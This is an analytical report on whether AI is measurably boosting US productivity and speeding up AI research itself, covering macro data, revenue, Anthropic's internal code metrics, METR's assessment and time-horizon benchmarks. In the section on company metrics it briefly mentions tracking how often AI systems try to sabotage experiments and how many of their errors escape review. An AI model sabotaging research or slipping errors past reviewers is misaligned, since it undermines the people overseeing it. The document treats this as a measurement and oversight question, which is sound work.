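The third-quarter figure comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and the last row from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity growth was 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% in three quarters of one year, and no plausible change in AI explains swings that large.

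Syverson estimates that US productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the previous decade. If that lasted ten years, GDP per person would end up 7% higher than at the old rate. The timing makes it hard to credit AI, because the improvement began before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small and unusually many Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues also think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

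If AI had become the main cause, growth should have risen as adoption spread. The bureau's September release puts growth in the business sector, including farms, at 3.0% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Other factors may have slowed growth, but it is hard to see a large and growing contribution from AI in these figures.

Syverson also found that productivity tended to rise more in industries where more firms had adopted AI by 2025, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, where productivity rose a lot although few shops use AI. Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is "thin statistical ice".

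Part of the recent strength in productivity comes from slow growth in hours worked. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) quotes economists who link it to weak hiring and a labour force that is barely growing. When sales rise and firms don't hire, output per hour goes up whatever tools people use. AI could still be part of the explanation if it is one reason firms aren't hiring.

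Economists also disagree about total factor productivity. Syverson finds the same improvement in it as in labour productivity. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that it contributed nothing to the growth in 2024 and 2025, and that its contribution had turned negative in 2026.

Revisions to productivity data can also be larger than any effect of AI that economists are looking for. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters but left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. These revisions changed the mind of the economist Alex Imas, who had until then seen no AI gains in the national data (Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). A month earlier Brynjolfsson had declared the AI take-off visible after statisticians cut their estimate of new American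 jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, but the bureau's later figure for the business sector is 2.2%. The bureau first estimated growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8% for nonfarm businesses, and its September release gives 1.6% for the whole business sector. Growth in the two sectors differed by only 0.2 points in each of the next two quarters, so most of that drop is due to revision.

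Furman's July estimate, one of the few with a number, was that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. Growth of 2.1% a year instead of 1.5% over six and a half years adds up to about four points, so AI would account for roughly an eighth of the improvement. By Hulten's theorem, a 10% saving on a twentieth of all work would produce the same half-point gain. Half a point is also most of the 0.66% that Acemoglu expected over ten years, although Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity. If Furman is right, AI's effect is already larger than the most sceptical forecast implies for this stage, but still too small to detect without assumptions.

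### The data-centre boom

AI's most visible effect on GDP comes from spending on data centres and the equipment inside them, which has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). This effect doesn't depend on how well AI works, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if it then stands empty.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, mostly computers. Imports add nothing to American GDP, so about 0.3% remains, which is also his estimate of the spending's total effect on GDP. The stock market adds about as much, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. With both effects included, GDP is about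 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 points lower.

These are effects on demand. Furman leaves productivity gains out of the simulation because the signs of them are, in his words, "debatable and not large". He also notes that the result comes from a single model, and the import share is an assumption. Even so, an analyst who credited strong GDP growth in 2026 to AI making workers more efficient would be mistaking a building boom for productivity growth. The building does show that companies with inside knowledge of AI expect it to become very valuable, though they could be wrong.

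### AI companies' revenue

Revenue responds much faster than productivity, since a customer who finds a model useful can start paying the same day. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He finds that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. These figures exclude Google, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest.

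Companies' combined revenue growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Suppose one company earns $9 billion a year and triples its revenue annually, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from $10 billion to $37 billion to $181 billion, so its annual growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold. Todd thinks this effect explains much of the observed rise in growth, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and the smaller Anthropic about tenfold.

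Prices also affect how well revenue reflects capability. If a company halves its prices and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by only half. Todd estimates that an hour-long coding task costs about $0.30 in computing and would cost $30 if a person did it, so revenue can leave out nearly all of the value. Supply can also limit revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubted that this growth could continue because there were not enough chips to serve the demand. When chips are scarce, revenue tracks the number of data centres more closely than the quality of the models.

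Losses have the opposite effect. If investors' money pays for part of each answer, customers buy more than they would at full cost. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Some of that loss comes from research on future models, so it doesn't directly measure the discount users receive.

Accounting caused the largest error of 2026. In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was $20 billion too high by the company's usual method, because somebody had adjusted the figure to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The model's developer can report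 either $100 or $80 for the sale, and both are defensible. But anyone who compared the $70 billion with an older figure calculated the usual way would have found 40% growth that never happened. Comparing the two companies' unadjusted figures would also have been a mistake.

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though the company says it is growing rapidly. In that time its models settled the local smoothing conjecture and refuted ETH. Few customers pay for proofs, and OpenAI was competing with rivals for those who pay for code. Industry-wide revenue avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't change when a customer moves from one AI company to another.

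### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

Some economists ask whether AI could make growth itself accelerate without limit. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set out a model of how that might happen and tests for whether it was about to. The crucial quantity is again the elasticity of substitution σ, here between labour and capital such as computers. If labour earns one share of income and capital the rest, then in the standard model

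capital's share / labour's share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose capital earns 45% of income. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in capital per worker cuts its share to 8%, because machines become plentiful and the remaining human work becomes the scarce and expensive part. At σ = 1.25, the same rise lifts capital's share to 56%, and a thousandfold rise lifts it to 77%. Above σ = 1, cheap computing can keep replacing people, and output can grow as fast as anyone can build machines.

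The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* monitors six indicators that Nordhaus proposed. The table gives recent readings for four of them, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Furman. The investment figures are only an indirect guide to the capital stock.

| Indicator | What to expect before an explosion | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rising | 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947 |
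| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Labour's share at 52.8%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising, perhaps ever faster | Business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982 |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rising | Investment in computers, communications equipment and data centres up sharply, other private investment down from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP |

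Three of the four indicators have moved in the direction Nordhaus's model predicts, but the investment boom could raise the last two on its own, and labour's share had been falling since about 2000. Productivity growth, the indicator that matters most to living standards, has only risen back to its long-run average. Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that an explosion was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates its tracker every month, saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 2026.

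The tests are also slow. Productivity growth would speed up only after firms had reorganised, and even then measured growth would understate the improvement because of the J-curve. If AI began to replace labour on a large scale, the people affected might notice a year or more before the change appeared in the statistics.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets can respond before productivity does, because prices depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that if investors expected explosive growth within a few decades, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save, so rates would rise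 in that case too.

The usual formula for the first effect is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%.

The rate on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). If the whole rise reflected hopes of explosive growth, the formula (with γ at 1, and adapted for uncertainty) would imply a remarkable change of opinion, with investors now seeing about a 15% chance of growth running ten points above normal for the next decade.

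But the bond rate includes inflation. Pay figures in the bureau's September release imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.5% a year earlier. If investors expect even part of that rise in inflation to last, real rates have risen by less than a point. AI may have contributed to the inflation, since the New York Fed (2026) finds that demand from AI companies has been pushing up prices, including those of consumer electronics. Baker reports that most commentators blame AI spending for higher rates, though he suspects investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres would push rates up even if nobody expected faster growth.

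Share prices have moved far more than bonds. In July, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) described a gap between financial markets, which react strongly to AI news, and data on output and jobs, which show little change. Shareholders can be optimistic about a few companies' profits without expecting the whole economy to grow rapidly, which would explain why bonds have moved less.

Real interest rates could be low even if investors expect AI to make the country richer. People who also expect AI to take their own jobs would save more, and enough of them would push rates down.

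## Output signals inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies get new models weeks or months before customers do, many of them can program, and they don't need to negotiate a contract with a supplier. If better models raise output, the effect should appear there first. Anthropic's staff were already using its Mythos Preview model in March 2026, a month before the company published a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to figures Kwa cites, the code they merged per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

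Near-universal adoption also simplifies the arithmetic. In the adoption identity, R = 1 + a(u − 1), so when a is close to 1, the rise in output per person is close to u. There is no need to guess how many people use AI, whereas that uncertainty is a major obstacle to interpreting an app store's totals. The remaining difficulty is that a research company wants better models, but code is easier to count.

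### Anthropic's code

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. Code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times its 2024 level. (The essay also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but the climb had begun by then.)

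If each engineer's output is eight times as high as before AI and Claude writes 80% of it, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as before. More likely, Claude writes more than 80% of the code. Anthropic acknowledges that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the remaining 20% includes files that other software generates automatically. Its leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

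The share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of capability. AI could write all of a company's code and save little time if typing was never what slowed the company down. Companies also count differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. If another company reports 80%, the gap may reflect different counting methods as much as different tools.

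Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that Claude now checks proposed changes before staff merge them. The company analyzed past changes and found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. This is a very large gain in speed uplift, but the value uplift is only what the company would have given up to get the fixes.

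### From eight times the code to a researcher's uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate how much more useful Anthropic's researchers had become, using little besides the eightfold figure. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. If s is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, then

value of research = (code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

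Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. It is the case σ = 1, in which people go on dividing their time as they did before. Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with the other work, so its quantity stays the same while code grows by a factor M. The value of research then grows by

V = M^s

Kwa sets s at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. With M = 8, V is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The same calculation gave METR's engineer a value uplift of 1.41 from twice as many pull requests.

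Kwa's result barely depends on σ, which describes whether coding and other work are complements or close substitutes, even though σ can matter more than anything else for large speed-ups. This is because Kwa starts from how much code people produced, not how much faster they write it. Code produced is speed multiplied by time, so an eightfold rise could come from a huge speed-up in less time or a smaller speed-up in more time.

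| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Value uplift, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5 the two kinds of work complement each other, so researchers use most of the time they save on coding to do more of everything else. Their code could grow eightfold only if AI made them 23 times as fast at writing it. They gain about as much as in the other cases because they now spend 83% of their time on the other work instead of 50%. At σ = 2 coding can largely replace other work, so researchers shift their time to it, and a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough for their code to grow eightfold.

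The agreement between these cases is partly luck. Kwa shows that σ has almost no effect when M is near 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that. If code had grown a hundredfold, the same method would give an uplift of 3.8 at σ = 0.5 and 26 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code keeps growing.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out low values of σ. At σ = 0 code could at most double, since extra code would be useless without more of the other work. At σ = 0.3 researchers would have to write code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. But Demirer and colleagues' best fit for autocomplete was 0.25, although they measured something slightly different: how well code substitutes for human work at each stage of making software. At 0.25 researchers would have to write code about 270 times as fast. Someone who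 trusts the lower figure can therefore take the implausible speed-up as evidence that much of the new code adds little to anyone's research.

### Corrections to the estimate

The share of time spent coding matters much more than σ. An eightfold rise gives an uplift of 1.87 if researchers spent 30% of their time on code before AI, and 4.29 if they spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share but keeps it at one half throughout.

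He also considers whether AI writes more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial had completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa's central estimate is that their changes were 1.83 times as long with it. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, for an uplift of about 2.1. The evidence for 1.83 is weak, because its confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, which would put the uplift anywhere from 2.56 down to 1.76, and because the developers were using models from early 2025.

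Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 times should therefore be mostly real, unless researchers have stopped reading the code and so don't notice it getting longer. Anthropic could test this with little effort by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then comparing how much is left.

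Accounting for low-value code lowers the estimate further. AI probably speeds up unimportant code, such as a quick chart, more than code that a large training run depends on. In one of Kwa's examples, AI makes people 13.8 times as fast at low-stakes code but only 2.4 times as fast at high-stakes code. Under assumptions like these, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, or between 1.84 and 2.08 after the correction for wordiness. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa reports that people at METR now generate diagrams and web interfaces they would never have written by hand.

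Nate Rush, a METR colleague and co-author of the first developer trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. He argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 by Kwa's formula. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about whom the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average could fall if sales staff start to code, or rise if occasional contributors stop. More generally, he thinks no single metric can give a full picture at this stage.

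Other corrections would raise the estimate, because AI probably helps with more than code. If it makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uncorrected figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic offers some evidence on that half. It picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, acted as judge. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

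Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The estimate depends heavily on a guessed share of coding time, so the code figures support little more than a range of about 1.5 to 3.

### Why research speeds up less than researchers do

Even a perfect estimate of researchers' uplift would overstate how much faster AI improves. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and someone who designs tests three times as fast will spend more time waiting for chips. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, suggests that the speed of research on algorithms is roughly

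(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Doubling both doubles the speed, but doubling the uplift alone raises it by only 46%. Greenblatt also attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms, and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't accelerate. The table applies his formula to several estimates of the uplift.

| Researcher uplift | Where it comes from | Speed of algorithm research | Speed of AI progress |
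|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's own guess | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.1 | Kwa, corrected for wordiness | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| 2.83 | Kwa, uncorrected | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | Needed to double AI progress | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. With an uplift of 4, AI progress would then be 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast, depending on the order.

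Because of this distinction, two findings that seem contradictory can both be true. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Three months later, Kwa concluded that Anthropic's researchers were probably more than twice as productive. Anthropic also estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, or roughly 40x if uplift is measured by the staff poll. Redwood Research puts the requirement at about 5x, so the two disagree by a factor of eight about how much uplift the company needed, and therefore about how close it was.

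### What staff say

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's first trial had shown how far developers can misjudge this. An earlier survey by the company found a median of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a post relayed in *wunan's shortform*. A mean that far above the median implies that a few people reported very large gains.

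Greenblatt objects that "four times" could mean several things. AI might be as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It might be as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less, because a larger staff can't divide every task. Or last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI. This is a speed uplift, which is a poor measure of value. His own estimate of 1.55 uses the first meaning, and he suspects that well-informed Anthropic staff would put it nearer 1.5 than 4. He would like outsiders to survey employees who understand these differences, even if the sample is not representative.

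In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and framing problems. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's original case alone.

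A survey with those faults can still show a trend if the company repeats it unchanged and the bias stays constant. The bias may change, though, because staff get used to a tool and raise their expectations, and they may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does all of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

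METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

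When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a researcher uplift of about 3.8, well above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring. The uplift may have grown by October, computing power may limit research less than the formula implies, or AI may have caused less of the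 acceleration than METR guesses.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes the best case for giving AI less credit. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic had no similar speedup until late 2025, and may simply have adopted large-scale training of reasoning a year later. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and ruling out extra computing power doesn't rule out a better training method. A one-off change of method should leave progress at its new speed, whereas help from AI should keep speeding it up as the models improve.

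The shape of the data is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that this reading fails once internal models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. A jump and a faster slope would have different implications for next year, but they are hard to tell apart with data from only a few models.

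METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. It adds that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

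A company's public summary can leave out important details. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

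METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and ordinary work inside AI companies is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap doesn't rule out an acceleration, since both horizons can be growing, but it is a reason not to treat a doubling on benchmarks as a doubling of useful research.

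### What companies could measure and outsiders could check

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments and how many of their errors escape review. The table covers six that relate more directly to how much AI contributes.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes | What outsiders can do |
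|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Build the tracking software |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same work | Funding, the job market | Estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn |
| How the company uses computing power | More of it running models for its own staff | More efficient models, customer demand | Make rough estimates from spending |
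| Computing's share of research spending | A rising share | Chip prices, larger training runs | Use published accounts, where they are detailed enough |
| Computing power needed for a given score | A faster yearly fall | Better data, larger training runs | Calculate it where companies disclose enough |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains | Novelty, changed expectations | Design standard questions |

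Time records would help most with Kwa's calculation. They would replace the guess that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and show whether researchers now spend closer to 17% or 83% of their time on it, which would narrow the estimate of σ. Software could collect these records by classifying what is on a researcher's screen, though staff may reasonably object.

Headcount is easier to check but harder to interpret. People can become more valuable as AI takes over parts of their work, so a company might hire more researchers right up until it needs very few. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with all measures of automation. AI could do nearly all the work while progress stayed limited by one task that only people could do, such as choosing a research direction. Automating that task might then greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

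Without a company's help, outsiders can plot the benchmark scores of public models, as nostalgebraist did, and study the code that AI companies publish, as Epoch AI did with Codex. But they can't see the internal models that changed the result in METR's data, or how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even how much computing power they used for training runs.

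Outsiders depend on companies to report the rest, and a company might understate automation if it fears government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals, and that independent organisations run surveys and verify results. An auditor would need access to the private figures to verify the results properly.

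## How forecasts are made from benchmarks and what the scores miss

Most forecasts of AI progress start from benchmark scores because outsiders can run benchmarks without seeing a company's private records. Raw scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't exceed 100%, and nobody has yet written the tests that would challenge the models of 2029. To avoid this problem, METR graded tasks by how long they take people, which gives a scale with no upper limit.

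### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR hires contractors skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

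Each model then attempts about 230 tasks, several times each, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) fits a curve to these results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model has a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 80% on a task of 1.2 hours, 50% on one of 12 hours and 33% on one of 40 hours. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, here 1.2 hours, which is a better guide to how much work one can hand over without checking it.

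A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and agents usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

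The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The models released from 2019 to early 2025 fell close to a straight line, and the horizon doubled about every seven months.

### Extrapolating the trend

If the horizon doubles every D days, then after d days it is

h × 2^(d/D)

The table starts from Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and compares the seven-month doubling time with two estimates from 2026. Malo and colleagues find that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months, or 105 days.

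| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon in February 2028 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (213 days) | 39 hours | 129 hours | April 2028 |
| 129 days | 85 hours | 606 hours | June 2027 |
| 105 days | 134 hours | 1,486 hours | March 2027 |

The fastest forecast is about three times the slowest after one year and more than eleven times after two. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods, and choosing a period means guessing whether the recent pace will last. METR's update of 20 November 2026 supports the faster forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On the seven-month trend, models would not have reached that level until February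 2027.

A forecast depends as much on its starting point as on its doubling time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). With a doubling time of 129 days, a forecast starting from the low end would reach a working month in November 2027, while one starting from the high end would have reached it in July 2026. That 15-month gap is slightly larger than the gap between the slowest and fastest rows of the table.

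### Combining many tests in one index

Epoch AI deals with the ceiling on scores differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. The model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from every score it has. Suppose a is 0.1 and a new model raises C from 150 to 160. On an easy benchmark, with D at 130, the score goes from 88% to 95%. On a hard one, with D at 160, it goes from 27% to 50%. The index treats the two changes as the same improvement, so a new model doesn't have to take old, easy tests, provided that enough models have taken both old and new ones.

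The ECI scale sets GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. If that continued, the best model of June 2027 would score about 177, but nobody can say what work a model with that score could do. Forecasters therefore convert ECI scores into time horizons, so the forecasts contain the errors of both measures. The index is also imprecise among the newest models. The interval for Fable 5 begins at 159.3, below the central estimate of 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out seven weeks earlier.

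### Running out of hard tasks

According to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Later models have almost no room to score higher on these benchmarks.

METR has also run out of tasks long enough to measure the strongest models reliably. None of the roughly 230 tasks in the suite it used in early 2026 is longer than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, called the suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so its upper bound was about four times its lower bound. For Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the upper bound was twelve times the lower bound.

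With so few hard tasks, small details of the method can change the result substantially. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. This happens because models occasionally fail trivial tasks, which flattens the fitted curve so that it falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

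In another check, METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. The horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most models' horizons barely changed. Such a drop would be expected if Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks, but the company told METR that it hadn't. METR thinks the difference comes from a few optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 is good at.

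The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts by contractors fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest are probably a little shorter than they look, because extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to chance. One correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

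These errors affect the trend much less than they affect any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. One possible exception is that METR's stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the trend slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this.

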